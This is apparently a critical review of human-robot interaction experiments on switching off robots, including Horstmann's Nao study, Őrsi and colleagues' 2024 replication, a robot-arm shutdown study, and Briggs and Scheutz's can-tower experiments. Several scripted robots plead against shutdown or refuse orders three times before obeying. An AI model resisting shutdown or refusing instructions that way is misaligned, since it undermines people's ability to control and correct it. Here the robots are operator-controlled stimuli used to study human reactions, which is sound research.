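The researchers judge two of these predictions more generously. They call the one about the longest hesitation "partly supported", presumably because the objection had a different effect after each of the two interactions. But people hesitated longest with the functional robot, not the social one as predicted. The researchers also count the last prediction as fully supported, although the result for enthusiasm has a p-value of 0.077, above their limit of 0.05.

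The predictions about attitudes were also easier to meet than the others because they specified only that attitudes would matter, not in which direction. In their introduction, the researchers argued that technology enthusiasts would be reluctant to switch off the robot after a social interaction, but in the experiment, enthusiasts took longer to switch it off after a functional one.

Horstmann and colleagues conclude that their study supports and extends the media equation. The effect of the objection fits the theory, since about three in ten people granted the robot's wish to stay on, as they might have granted a person's. The effect of the robot's manner is harder to fit. If people respond to social cues automatically, a robot that had spent ten minutes joking, confiding and saying it looked forward to seeing them again should have been at least as hard to switch off as one that read out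 progress reports. Instead, people took longer to switch off the robot that read out progress reports, and the robot's manner made no clear difference to whether they switched it off.

They also argue that the objection worked by making the robot seem autonomous and therefore alive. They could have checked this, because participants filled in the Godspeed questionnaires on anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability and perceived intelligence, but the paper analyses only likeability. It doesn't report whether people who heard Nao object found it more alive, or whether those who left it on did. Bartneck's group had already made a similar comparison in Kyoto.

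### A request or a free choice?

The wording of the offer left people free to do nothing, but in the silent condition all but one tried to switch the robot off. They had no obvious reason to, since Nao was not in the way and the instructor was coming back. Many probably took the offer as a hint about what they were supposed to do next, as people often do when someone in charge says they may do something.

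The researchers later asked participants how they had understood the wording, on a scale from 1 ("request") to 5 ("free choice"). The average answer was 2.92, close to the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 1.55. Answers spread evenly over all five points would have given a standard deviation of about 1.4. The larger value means that answers gathered towards the two ends, so some participants heard a request and others a free choice, rather than everyone finding the wording ambiguous.

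This affects how to interpret the 13 decisions to leave the robot on. Someone who thought they had a free choice did the robot a favour without giving anything up, while someone who thought they had been asked to switch it off put the robot's wish above the instructor's. Popular Science wrote that 13 people "refused to comply altogether", which fits only the second case. The paper doesn't break the ratings down by what people did, so readers can't tell how many of the 13 thought they were refusing anything. Even a breakdown would be hard to interpret, because participants gave the rating after deciding, and those who had left the robot on had a motive to remember the offer as a free choice.

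The other ratings suggest that most people did not agonise over the decision. On sliders from 1 to 101, participants rated both its ease and their certainty about it at 75 on average. Their scruples about switching the robot off averaged 39, with answers spread over most of the scale. But the researchers published these ratings only for all 85 participants together, and half of them had never heard the robot object. Those whom Nao begged may have felt a good deal more discomfort than the averages suggest.

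Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, saw the mild wording as a limitation because the 2018 experimenter only mentioned switching off as a possibility and did not explicitly request it. In their experiment, they told participants at the start to switch the robot off at the end, so anyone who gave in to its objection would be going against a human instruction.

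## When the objection contradicts an instruction: experiments from 2019 to 2024

Five years before Őrsi and colleagues published their experiment, Spatola (2019) had already studied how people respond when a person asks them to switch off a robot and the robot protests. In *Switch off a Robot, Switch off a Mind?*, Spatola examined whether people's beliefs about the mind affect which of the two they follow.

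### Dualists and computationalists

Dualists believe that the mind is separate from the body and has non-material qualities that no machine can copy, while computationalists believe that it is a kind of information processing, so a robot that did the right processing could have a mind. According to Őrsi and colleagues, who based their own design partly on Spatola's, dualists tended to have more negative attitudes towards robots and were more likely to switch the robot off. In their summary of Spatola's study, they don't say how large the effect was, and they note that Spatola reported relationships between variables but not how many people left the robot on.

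This direction is expected, since someone who thinks no machine could have a mind has little reason to worry about a robot's protests. But Spatola measured these beliefs and did not try to change them, so the influence could run the other way. People who dislike robots may be quicker to deny that a machine could think. Religion could also influence both the belief and the behaviour. Spatola considered religious beliefs especially important, but for practical reasons sorted participants' religious views into the same two groups.

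Researchers could test the direction of causation by randomly choosing which belief to encourage in each participant. In *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), participants watched a video of philosophical arguments that a robot either could or could not have a conscious mind. They then wrote down why those arguments were probably right, which makes people more likely to adopt a view. After seeing a picture of Erica, a humanoid robot, they answered questions about shopping or eating where such a robot worked, and about having one as a companion. A switch-off experiment could begin with the same videos.

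Even then, a computationalist can expect machines to have minds one day and still be sure that Nao has none. Thellman and Ziemke (2026) asked 66 people whether the mental states that people see in robots are real, and found them more inclined to deny it for today's robots than for robots in principle. Bartneck wrote to Popular Science that "the robots of today do not care," which leaves open whether future robots could.

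Other people fit neither camp. *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* (Datteri, 2025) lists several other positions, including agnosticism, which leaves the question open, and fictionalism. Fictionalists talk about a robot's feelings much as readers talk about the feelings of a character in a novel. They could leave a begging robot on without thinking it felt anything.

A belief in spirits could also make people more receptive to a robot's objection. *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2022) surveyed 270 people from 27 countries about animism, the belief that spirits exist in all material things. Animism was linked to how much people attributed thoughts, emotions and intentions to robots. Someone who believes that a machine contains both matter and a separate spirit is a kind of dualist, but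 has good reason to listen when a robot objects.

A questionnaire may miss dualism in people who have never thought about it. *Are You a Closet Dualist?* describes the psychologist Paul Bloom's proposal that dualism comes from a clash between two ways of understanding the world. People expect objects to move only when something touches them. A hand is an object, yet it reaches for a cup because its owner wants coffee. People can resolve the conflict by concluding that minds aren't physical, and they may do so without putting it into words.

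Spatola (2020), in *Would You Turn Off a Robot because It Confronts You*, considered another possible motive, that the robot reminds people of their own mortality. Őrsi and colleagues were interested instead in people's attitudes to robots and in whether it matters who has been giving orders to whom.

### A path across the tiles

Őrsi and colleagues recruited English-speaking students in Hungary between October 2021 and October 2022. They kept 106 of the 114 participants, 76 women and 30 men with an average age of 21. They excluded two because of their age and six for switching Nao off before it could object. None of the 106 had any personal experience with humanoid robots. Most received 3,000 forints, but 33 psychology students from the first two weeks received nothing. Payment made no measurable difference to what participants did or how long they took.

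Participants found Nao switched off on a table. They filled in a questionnaire about robots, and the experimenter explained the task and told them to switch the robot off when they had finished. They then switched it on themselves, so they had handled its controls once before it objected.

The experimenter stayed in the room behind a movable partition, on the pretext that the robot should not be left unattended, and secretly controlled it from a laptop. Participants could therefore ask the experimenter what to do, whereas those in the 2007 and 2018 experiments were alone with the robot and had to decide for themselves.

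The task took place on a grid of three by seven tiles with pictures of landscapes, which Nao had to cross one tile at a time. The researchers assigned participants to one of three positions:

- **Equal.** The participant, represented by a small figure, and the robot each had a route to complete, but each knew only the other's. They took turns asking whether they could make a particular step, and a "no" cost them the turn.
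- **Superior.** Only Nao moved, and the participant allowed or forbade each step.
- **Communication only.** Nobody moved. The participant described a route through the imaginary landscape, and Nao made a few remarks, such as "Wow, that's great!" near the end.

The researchers scripted the game in advance. Nao always took the same path and asked to make the same wrong moves. Participants in the equal position had no real route, and Nao forbade a set number of their steps.

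The researchers expected more people to do as Nao asked when they were its equals than when they were its superiors. People have more influence over those who depend on them, and participants needed the robot's help only when they were its equals. The researchers also cite an experiment in which a robot was more persuasive as an equal than as a superior, but this is weaker support because the experiment did not include a robot that took orders.

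As the participant was about to switch Nao off, it said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." The experimenter did not repeat the instruction, even if the participant hesitated for a long time.

### One in three

The researchers counted 35 of the 106 participants, or 33%, as leaving the robot on.

| Position | Participants | Switched it off | Counted as leaving it on | Share leaving it on |
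|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 38 | 25 | 13 | 34% |
| Superior | 35 | 25 | 10 | 29% |
| Communication only | 33 | 21 | 12 | 36% |

The paper rounds the share for the superior position down to 28%. The differences between the positions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.78), so the results did not support the researchers' main prediction.

The experiment was too small to rule out a real difference, though. The equal and superior positions were about 6 percentage points apart, with a margin of error of about 21 points. The researchers had calculated that 108 people would give them an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a small one.

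The communication-only group had the highest share, although one person fewer would have put it below the equal group. If depending on a robot makes people more willing to do as it asks, this group should have had the lowest share, because the participants and the robot didn't need each other. The researchers point out that participants in this group also talked with Nao the most. Perhaps the extra conversation made up for the lack of a shared task.

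### What counted as leaving the robot on

According to the abstract, a third of the participants "complied with the robot's request and refrained from turning it off". The procedure describes a weaker criterion, under which the researchers counted people as leaving the robot on if they told the experimenter either that they did not want to switch it off or that they did not know what to do.

The paper does not separate the 35 into people who refused and people who were unsure. Its discussion section suggests that many wanted guidance: "Instead of turning the robot off, they asked the experimenter for further directions." The experimenter then assured them that they could safely switch Nao off and that this would not harm the robot. It is unclear from the description of the procedure whether the experimenter also told this to people who had refused.

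The description continues, "Either way, they turned the robot off." Taken literally, this means that all 106 participants switched Nao off, as all 38 had switched off iCat in 2007. The objection made some people stop and speak to the experimenter, but a few reassuring words overcame their reluctance. The paper does not discuss this result, although it is better evidence of how people weigh a robot's wishes against a person's than the 33% figure is.

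However, besides repeating the instruction, the reassurance removed any worry about harming the robot, whether participants were thinking of its feelings or its price. In interviews afterwards, the researchers noted remarks such as "I was afraid of ruining it" from six people and dismissive remarks such as "But it's just a robot" from ten. The interviews reveal little about people's reasons, because the researchers sorted the answers by emotion and the paper doesn't report which of these people had left the robot on.

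Őrsi and colleagues count people who ask for directions as having followed the robot, but those people haven't necessarily sided with it. The researchers warn that people might one day follow a robot through a burning building in the opposite direction to the exit signs. Under their rule, someone in that building who stopped to ask a firefighter whether to believe the robot or the signs would count as having followed the robot.

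The 2024 rule also classed undecided people as leaving the robot on much sooner than the 2018 rule did. Horstmann and colleagues gave people a couple of minutes, so someone who wavered for a minute and then pushed the button counted as switching Nao off. In 2024, someone who asked for help after ten seconds counted as leaving the robot on. The 2024 researchers present their 33% as almost the same as the 2018 result, but the two figures measure different things.

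The experiment had no condition in which Nao stayed silent, and even the communication-only group, which the paper calls the "control", heard the same objection as the others. Some participants might have spoken to the experimenter even if Nao had said nothing. They had just finished an odd task in a foreign language, and the person in charge was behind a screen, so they might naturally have asked, "Shall I switch it off now?" Such questions would probably have been rare after a clear instruction. In the 2018 experiment, only one person left a silent Nao on, but those participants had nobody in the room to ask.

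The six people who switched Nao off too early to hear its objection also affect the figure slightly. They evidently had no doubt about following the instruction. If all six had heard the objection and still switched the robot off, 35 of 112 people, or 31%, would have left it on.

### Slow to give in, quick to refuse

The experimenter used a phone stopwatch to time each decision from the end of Nao's plea until the participant started pressing the button, or said they didn't want to switch the robot off or didn't know what to do. The times averaged 19.6 seconds, with a standard deviation of 23.4, so a few very long ones probably raised the average, as in 2018. Unlike the 2018 average, which covered only people who tried to switch the robot off, this one includes every participant.

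Őrsi and colleagues found that people in the superior position were faster to refuse the robot's request and slower to accept it. They show the group averages only in a chart, but their regression table makes it possible to calculate them. The column labelled as effect sizes appears to contain t-values, which divide an effect by its uncertainty, since the numbers match the p-values beside them. Together with the group sizes and the published spread, they give these approximate averages, which also reproduce the overall 19.6 seconds:

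| Position | Time to switch the robot off | Time until counted as leaving it on |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 15 seconds (25 people) | 27 seconds (13 people) |
| Superior | 9 seconds (25 people) | 45 seconds (10 people) |
| Communication only | 18 seconds (21 people) | 24 seconds (12 people) |

The researchers suggest that people who have been directing a robot are the least willing to accept that it could control them, and so would find its request easy to dismiss.

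There is moderate evidence that they were slower to grant it. Their average of 45 seconds differs from the equal group's 27 (p = 0.05) and the communication-only group's 24 (p = 0.02), but it comes from ten people. If two of them took two minutes each, the other eight averaged about 26 seconds, close to the equal group's average.

The evidence that people in the superior position refused faster is weaker. The paper reports no separate test of this, and the reconstructed averages give p-values of about 0.3 against the equal group and 0.14 against the communication-only group. These p-values are based on the spread of all decision times. A test of only the people who switched the robot off could be more sensitive, because their times probably varied less.

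The evidence is stronger for a combined effect of position and decision. The difference in times between the two kinds of decision was larger in the superior position than in the equal position (p = 0.027) or the communication-only position (p = 0.008). Position and decision together explained only 19% of the variation in times.

The counting rule also makes the slow decisions hard to interpret. Someone who wavers for 45 seconds and then says "I don't know what to do" has failed to decide and is asking for help, not slowly giving in to the robot. Perhaps people who had just been in charge were reluctant to ask and tried for longer to decide for themselves.

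### The headline about attitudes

The abstract also reports that positive attitudes towards robots made people more likely to leave Nao on. The researchers had predicted that people with negative attitudes would be less likely to do so, but their planned direct test of this prediction found no significant difference.

Before the task, the researchers measured attitudes with 49 statements, which participants rated from −3 to +3. The statements formed twelve scales, on topics such as interest in robots, their usefulness and their appearance. The researchers used the eight scales whose statements received consistent enough ratings. The scale for negative attitudes, which includes "I feel scared around robots", met this standard only after they removed a statement.

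The planned test found no significant difference in negative attitudes between the 71 people who switched Nao off and the 35 who counted as leaving it on (p = 0.388). The two groups overlapped almost completely. If people from the two groups were paired at random, the person from one particular group would have the more negative attitude in about 55% of pairs, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

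The researchers then used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together change the odds of an either-or outcome. Their largest model had 21 terms, covering age, gender, position, attitudes and answers to the questionnaire after the experiment. It did not predict people's decisions significantly better than chance (p = 0.378). They tried smaller versions and kept the one that fitted best, which had three terms: negative attitudes, comfort with Nao and tension caused by its plea.

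In this model, negative attitudes did predict switching the robot off (p = 0.033). Each additional point on the scale multiplied the odds by 1.67, which would raise an average participant's chance of switching it off from 67% to 77%. The uncertainty is large, since the published figures are compatible with anything from a 4% increase in the odds to well over a doubling. The whole model explained about a tenth of the variation in what people did.

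Those figures are also too optimistic, because the researchers chose the model for its fit to the same data. There are 1,330 ways to pick three terms out of 21. The researchers presumably tried only a small fraction of them, but they don't report how many. The best of even a few dozen models will often look convincing by luck.

The model's other two terms, comfort and tension, are also a problem. Participants rated them after deciding whether to turn the robot off, so the ratings may partly result from the decision. One of the tension statements was "I was very unsure whether I should turn NAO off", and some participants counted as leaving the robot on only if they told the experimenter nearly the same thing. Including a result of the decision among its supposed causes can make attitudes seem linked to the decision when they are not.

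The model's result could still reflect something real. People who dislike robots might be more inclined to switch Nao off but also more easily alarmed when it pleads, which might make them stop and ask for help. These tendencies would cancel out in the planned test, but a model that included tension could separate them. To check this, researchers would need to specify the same model in advance and test it on new participants.

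Even if the result holds, it concerns negative attitudes, and people without such attitudes may be indifferent to robots. The final model omits the scales for interest in robots and familiarity with them. It also omits a score from the final questionnaire that the researchers named "positive attitude", based on statements such as "I think the NAO robot is very friendly".

Őrsi and colleagues write that both the 2018 experiment and Spatola's had already confirmed their prediction about negative attitudes. However, the published 2018 results linked these attitudes to how long people hesitated, not to whether they left the robot on, so Spatola's experiment is the only earlier support for the prediction.

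## Switching off a robot that does not object

Of the 2007, 2018 and 2024 experiments, only the 2018 one included a condition in which the robot did not object. In that condition, 41 of 42 people tried to switch Nao off. Horstmann and colleagues suspected that many participants saw no harm in switching the robot off unless it said it was afraid. The researchers asked all participants to write down what they had felt and thought when it was time to switch the robot off, but published only the reasons people gave for leaving it on.

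In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) studied how people interpret the shutdown of a silent robot and whether a gentler ending changes that interpretation.

### An arm that seemed interested in screws

Forty students at Reichman University in Israel, 20 women and 20 men with an average age of 23.5, took part for course credit. Each sat at a table facing a box, some screws and a Cyton Gamma 1500, an industrial robot arm with seven joints and no human features. The researcher told them the arm was learning to sort and would collect data while they worked. The students put the long screws on one side of the box and the short ones on the other, which took a little over two minutes.

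A hidden operator controlled the arm. As participants sat down, the arm leaned towards them and nodded twice. While they sorted, it bent over the screws and swept from side to side, or moved up and down between the screws and the participant. Fifteen people had watched these gestures in a pilot study and agreed on what they meant.

An arm that nods hello and follows someone's work is already behaving sociably, though Oberlender and Erel call this interaction neutral. They chose an industrial arm to find out whether people read social meaning into the shutdown of a robot that looks nothing like a person. A group whose arm stood still or only sorted screws would have helped to answer that. Without one, the experiment can't show whether people would react the same way to an ordinary factory arm.

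After the sorting, the researcher came back, asked the participant to move to a second table next to the power switch, and then asked them to switch the arm off to "prevent overheating". Participants had less reason to hesitate than in the earlier experiments, because switching the arm off would apparently protect it.

Participants in the robot-arm experiment also didn't have to touch the robot, because the switch was beside it, whereas Nao's button is on its body. Sörengård's 2024 thesis, *Switching off technology*, considers whether the type of robot and the position of the button influence people's decisions and emotions. The robot-arm experiment kept both the same for all participants and varied only what happened after they pressed the switch.

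For half of the participants, the switch cut all the motors at once, as it does on most robots, and the arm collapsed. For the other half, the arm slowly folded into itself before the motors lost power. An animator and a specialist in human-robot interaction had designed this movement to look like falling asleep. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the two endings, balancing the groups for gender and for negative attitudes towards robots, which they had measured by email a few days earlier.

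### Dying or going to sleep

Participants then rated the arm on three of the Godspeed questionnaires, which use scales from 1 to 5, and described the experience in an interview.

| | Sudden stop (20 people) | Gradual fold (20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Described the shutdown in negative terms | 17 | 3 |
| Described it in neutral terms | 3 | 17 |
| Reported a negative reaction | 11 | 4 |
| Reported a positive reaction | 3 | 10 |
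| Suggested a different ending | 18 | 4 |
| Mean likeability | 3.49 | 3.84 |
| Mean animacy | 2.68 | 3.09 |
| Mean perceived intelligence | 3.05 | 3.61 |

After the sudden stop, 17 of 20 people used words about death or collapse, such as "lifeless" and "dying". One said the arm "broke its neck". Only 3 of 20 described the gradual fold negatively, including someone who briefly thought the arm had broken down. Most of the others said it was going to sleep or returning to its place. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference (p < 0.001).

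The paper concludes that all 40 participants anthropomorphised the shutdown, but some of its examples don't support this, because a machine can break down, close itself or return to its place without anyone thinking of it as a person. The contrast between the two endings doesn't depend on this stronger conclusion.

The interviews also show that people who described the shutdown in terms of death were not always distressed by it. Fourteen people in each group described their reaction to the shutdown. In the sudden-stop group, 11 reacted negatively. One woman called it "tragic" and "kind of sad", and another participant found the arm's collapse unsettling. But 17 people had described the shutdown in terms of death, so at least six of them reported no negative reaction. Three people reacted positively, including a man who found it "interesting and cool".

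After the gradual fold, 10 of the 14 reacted positively, and one man said the movement had calmed him. Four were uneasy, including a woman who said the arm "was there with you, and then it's not there anymore". The paper reports no test of the difference in reactions, but Fisher's exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.02.

Of the 20 people who saw the sudden stop, 18 suggested a different ending. Several proposed something close to the fold the other group had seen, such as the arm lowering itself slowly. This is some of the study's most useful evidence for designers, because these participants didn't know about the other ending.

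### More alive after going to sleep

Participants who saw the fold rated the arm as more alive, more intelligent and more likeable, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports p-values below 0.01 for animacy and intelligence, but in an ordinary two-sided test its t-values give p-values of about 0.02 and 0.015. For likeability, the p-value is about 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance. The differences in animacy and intelligence are probably real, but with 20 people per group their size is uncertain. The animacy difference is 0.41 points, with a margin of error of about 0.33.

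Oberlender and Erel took the ratings only once, after the shutdown, so the fold may have improved people's opinion of the arm, the collapse may have lowered it, or both. The fold also gave participants more smooth, apparently deliberate movement to judge, and such movement makes things look alive.

The group that spoke of death gave the arm the lower animacy ratings. This is a problem for taking their words literally, because only something that has been alive can die. Perhaps participants were rating the limp arm in front of them rather than the arm that had watched them work. Or they may have used "dying" as people do of a phone or a car battery, to mean that it had stopped, without implying that it had ever lived.

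### How spontaneous the descriptions were

Oberlender and Erel describe these comments as spontaneous because they had asked participants to describe their experience. However, their list of interview questions also includes a direct question about what happened when the researcher asked the participant to turn off the robot. Participants had just sorted screws for two minutes and pressed a switch, so they had little else to talk about, and an interviewer who wants to hear more encourages colourful answers.

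The questionnaire may have suggested some of the words participants used to describe the shutdown. Minutes before the interview, they had marked on it how dead or alive the arm seemed. The researchers themselves mention another possible influence, the tendency of participants to say what they think a study is looking for. They followed a strict interview protocol to limit it.

These influences affected both groups, so they can't easily explain why one group spoke of death and the other of sleep. But they make it risky to conclude that 85% of people would think of death whenever a robot stopped suddenly. A researcher who asked nothing and only recorded what people said as they pressed the switch might hear far fewer remarks about death.

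### Mourning robots that someone else switched off

People speak of robots dying even when no interviewer prompts them. For *Death of a Robot* (2020), Carter, Reig and colleagues collected Twitter posts about three robots that had stopped working or been discontinued: the Mars rover Opportunity and the home robots Jibo and Kuri. They mixed these with posts about dead celebrities, famous animals and the fire at Notre-Dame cathedral, removed names and other clues, and asked 354 people what each post was about. The raters chose "a human" 74% of the time, although only 32% of the posts were about humans.

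This shows that people mourn robots in much the same language as they mourn one another, though a human was also the natural guess once the clues were gone. In a larger set of posts, most of those about Opportunity addressed the rover as "you" or called it "he" or "she". But people used "R.I.P." almost exclusively for humans and animals, so they still made some distinction between robots and living things.

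People reacted more angrily when vandals destroyed hitchBOT, a talking robot that travelled by hitchhiking. Fraser, Zeller and colleagues (2019), in *How do we feel when a robot dies?*, found a strong negative response on Twitter and concluded that people saw the destruction as morally wrong. Some titles of research on Moxie, a discontinued companion robot for children, also refer to death, such as *I don’t Want You to Die* (2025) and *Rip Moxie* (Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues, 2026).

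None of these mourners had switched the robot off, and most had no say in its end. Many had followed or lived with it for far longer than two minutes. Their posts show that people readily describe the end of a robot as a death, but not whether they would hesitate to switch one off.

### A description is not a delay

Oberlender and Erel write that people commonly hesitate and show discomfort when they have to turn off a robot. The earlier experiments they cite don't show this for a silent robot, and their own work can't show it either, because they did not measure hesitation. They report no refusals, and their results show that all 40 participants turned the robot off.

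Participants saw the arm collapse only after they had pressed the switch, so seeing it couldn't have made them hesitate. They might have expected the arm to fold up neatly, or not thought about what it would do. One participant who saw the arm fold up had expected it to stay still.

People can therefore describe a shutdown as a death and still carry it out without delay. They may not think of death until after the shutdown, they may think of it and not mind, or they may mind but press the switch because someone asked them to. Sentiment and practicality can coexist. According to Carter and colleagues, a Japanese business that repaired AIBO robot dogs held Buddhist funeral rites for those it couldn't repair, and their parts could then be recycled.

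The 2018 experiment also found that participants who liked Nao better felt more stress afterwards but did not take longer to press the button. Distress afterwards is therefore a poor guide to how long a person hesitated. The effect on stress was small, about 0.08 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and the analysis included people who had heard the robot object.

An objection could change this by making people think about the robot's end while they can still prevent it. In 2018, Nao's plea described the shutdown in unpleasant terms before participants decided what to do. People who saw the arm collapse got a similar impression, but too late to affect their decision.

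Researchers could test whether such impressions matter without making the robot speak. Oberlender and Erel suggest studying people who switch a robot off several times. The second time, participants would know how the robot shuts down, and researchers could time how long they take to switch it off. If the thought of death makes people hesitate, those who saw the arm collapse should take longer. If perceived animacy matters more, as Bartneck and his colleagues argued in 2007, those who saw it go to sleep should take longer, because they rated it as more alive.

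## Robots that object to other orders

In the 2018 experiment, people were much more likely to leave Nao on if it objected. This may be because shutdown resembles death, but people might also give way when a robot objects to something trivial, such as knocking over a stack of cans. *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2014) tested this kind of objection in three experiments with 47 students at Tufts University in the United States. Briggs and Scheutz wanted to know whether a robot could talk a person out of an unethical order, and used the order to knock over the cans as a harmless substitute.

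### The red tower

Participants directed a Nao robot by voice to knock down three towers of aluminium cans, one blue, one yellow and one red. A briefing sheet listed the four commands the robot understood. The instructions were to bring down at least one tower, and the more cans participants knocked over, the better. So they could spare a tower and still complete the task.

Before the task, the experimenter left each participant alone with Nao on the pretext of checking a microphone. Nao put the last can on the red tower and raised its arms in triumph. "It took me a long time and I am very proud of it," it said. When the experimenter came back and carried Nao to the centre of the room, it asked them to be careful around its tower. The experimenter then left again and secretly controlled the robot.

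In the first experiment, ten people had a robot that obeyed every order, and another ten had a robot that objected to knocking down the red tower. At the first order, it said that it had just built the tower, and at the second, that it had worked hard on it. At the third, it said "Please, no!", knelt with its head in its hand and made sobbing noises. It walked towards the tower only at the fourth order, slowly and with its head down, and sobbed again around when the tower fell.

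All ten people with the obedient robot knocked down the red tower, compared with six of the ten whose robot objected. Briggs and Scheutz report a p-value of 0.043 from a one-sided test, which considers only a difference in the expected direction. The usual two-sided test gives 0.087, so this experiment is weak evidence by itself.

The comparison group was well chosen in one respect, because its obedient robot had also built the red tower, said how proud it was and asked people to be careful. All ten participants still had it knock the tower down, so knowing that the robot cared about its tower, or at least talked as if it did, was not enough to make any of them spare the tower.

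The researchers noted what people did when the robot objected, but not how long they hesitated. Eight of the ten sent it to a different tower. The other two had saved the red tower for last, so they had no other tower left. At least four of the eight must have returned to the red tower later, since six people in the group brought it down. Some participants tried to bargain. One said, "I want you to knock down the red tower and then rebuild it," although the robot supposedly understood only the four commands. Another rebuilt the yellow tower in front of the red one, hoping to trick the robot into walking through both.

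People whose robot objected were also less comfortable ordering it to knock down the red tower. They rated their comfort at 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 8.5 in the other group. But among those who heard the objection, comfort did not differ significantly between people who spared the tower and people who didn't.

### Objecting and refusing

In the switch-off experiments, participants could turn the dial or press the button whatever the robot said. In this experiment, the robot had to carry out the order itself. The obedient robot did so after one command, while the other robot refused three times and obeyed the fourth command.

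This makes the four spared towers harder to interpret. Someone who gave up after the second order may have felt sorry for the robot, or may have concluded that it would never obey. They probably didn't think it had misheard, because people rated the objecting robot's comprehension much higher than the obedient one's (7.9 against 4.1 out of 9). Briggs and Scheutz recorded how many refusals each person met before giving up, but didn't publish the counts. If most people who spared the tower had stopped only when the robot sobbed, pity would be a more likely explanation than impatience.

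The six participants who knocked the tower down had to repeat the order after the robot refused three times and made a display of crying, whereas participants in the 2018 experiment only had to hold down a button.

### Another robot's tower

The researchers ran a second experiment, in which all 13 people had the objecting robot, to find out why only some gave way. In a third experiment, with 14 people, one Nao finished the red tower while a second Nao was present. The experimenter then took the builder away, and the other robot did the task. It objected on the builder's behalf, saying that "Nao-7" had worked hard on the tower, and sobbed as before.

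In *When Robots Object*, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz later repeated the task with 42 people. Half heard Nao speak its objections, while the other half saw the same words on a laptop, with a beep to draw attention to them and a crying emoticon in place of the sobs.

| Experiment | What the robot did | Participants | Spared the red tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Obeyed | 10 | 0 |
| First | Objected over its own tower | 10 | 4 |
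| Second | Objected over its own tower | 13 | 8 |
| Third | Objected over another robot's tower | 14 | 7 |
| Later experiment | Objected aloud | 21 | 8 |
| Later experiment | Objected in writing | 21 | 11 |

Briggs and Scheutz report in their results that eight of the 13 people in the second experiment spared the tower, but they write in their discussion that six knocked it down, which would leave seven. The average ratings they published for the two groups are possible only with eight and five people, so eight is right. However, in their first report of the experiment, *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress* (2012), they mention in a footnote that one of the eight never tried to knock the red tower down and so never heard the objection. Of the 12 people who did hear it, seven spared the tower.

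Who built the tower made no clear difference. Half of the participants spared a tower built by another robot that had since left the room, about as many as spared one built by the robot taking the orders. In both experiments, the robot taking the orders pleaded, and sobbed if people persisted, so they may have been responding to its distress rather than to the harm done to the builder. With 13 and 14 participants, though, the experiments may have been too small to detect even a large difference.

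The robot did not need a human-like voice either. In the later experiment, more people spared the tower after written objections than after spoken ones, although the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54). Briggs and colleagues conclude instead that speech is probably slightly more persuasive, but they appear to have misread the direction of the difference in a second statistical analysis. They also report that the robot's appearance had no strong effect in an earlier experiment of theirs. It compared Nao with a Roomba Create, a disc-shaped robot that is related to the vacuum cleaner and could not kneel or hold its head.

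In the later experiment, too, many participants (29 of 42) sent the robot to another tower after it objected. Of these, 16 left the red tower standing, and 13 came back to it and had it knocked down.

Across all the experiments, 78 people faced an objecting robot and are not known to have avoided the order, and 37 of them (47%) spared the tower. None of the ten people with an obedient robot did, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p of about 0.004). But those ten people, all from the first experiment, are the only evidence about obedient robots. If 15% of people would spare the red tower without any objection, a group of ten would still include none of them about one time in five.

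In the second experiment, people who had the tower knocked down were more inclined than those who spared it to think that someone was controlling the robot remotely (7.6 against 4.4 out of 9), which was true. Perhaps they went ahead because they took the sobbing for a trick, or perhaps, after making a robot cry, they preferred to believe that a person was controlling it. The third experiment did not repeat the result. Its participants found the robot more autonomous than those in the second had, but they were no more likely to spare the tower.

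Briggs and Scheutz warn against expecting the same results when more is at stake. They doubt that many people would have spared the tower if they had been offered a lot of money to knock down all three.

### Robovie and the closet

Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, studied 90 children in Seattle who saw a robot's objection overruled but had no part in the decision. There were 15 boys and 15 girls at each of three ages: 9, 12 and 15. According to WNYC Studios' *I, Robovie*, the sessions took place in 2007, the same year as the iCat experiment.

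Each child spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a wheeled humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Robovie showed the child an aquarium, talked about its interest in coral and asked for help moving a ball out of its way. They played I Spy, a guessing game, and Robovie asked for a hug, which 94% of the children gave. While Robovie was guessing in the next round, a second experimenter came in and told Robovie it was no longer needed and would have to go into the closet.

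Robovie objected that stopping was unfair because it hadn't had enough chances to guess. The experimenter replied that Robovie was just a robot and that this didn't matter to it. Robovie answered that it did matter and that the remark had hurt its feelings. At the closet door it said, "I'm scared of being in the closet. It's dark in there," but the experimenter put it in anyway.

Another researcher then interviewed the child for 50 minutes. The table gives the percentage of children who agreed with each statement.

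| Statement | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 | 60 |
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
| It was not all right to stop Robovie's turn | 70 | 93 | 57 | 73 |
| Robovie was right that stopping was unfair | 90 | 100 | 73 | 88 |

More children disapproved of interrupting Robovie's game than of putting the robot in the closet, even though it had said it was afraid of the closet. Children are familiar with unfairness in games, and they had just seen Robovie lose its turn, but to object to the closet they had to believe that a robot could mind the dark.

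The children saw Robovie as something between a person and a thing. Nearly all (98%) said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet in a similar situation, and all said it was fine to put a broom there. Kahn and colleagues counted a child as making a moral judgment only if the child thought the act was wrong, thought it would still be wrong in a country where people did it all the time, and gave a reason such as fairness or harm. By this stricter standard, 31% judged it immoral to put Robovie in the closet, compared with 74% for a person. Only 14% said that nobody could own Robovie, and 11% that nobody could sell it.

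The 15-year-olds were clearly more sceptical than the younger children. The study had no adult group, so the researchers couldn't tell whether this scepticism grows with age or is strongest in adolescence. Either way, the overall figures don't reliably indicate how the university students in the other experiments would have judged the same scene.

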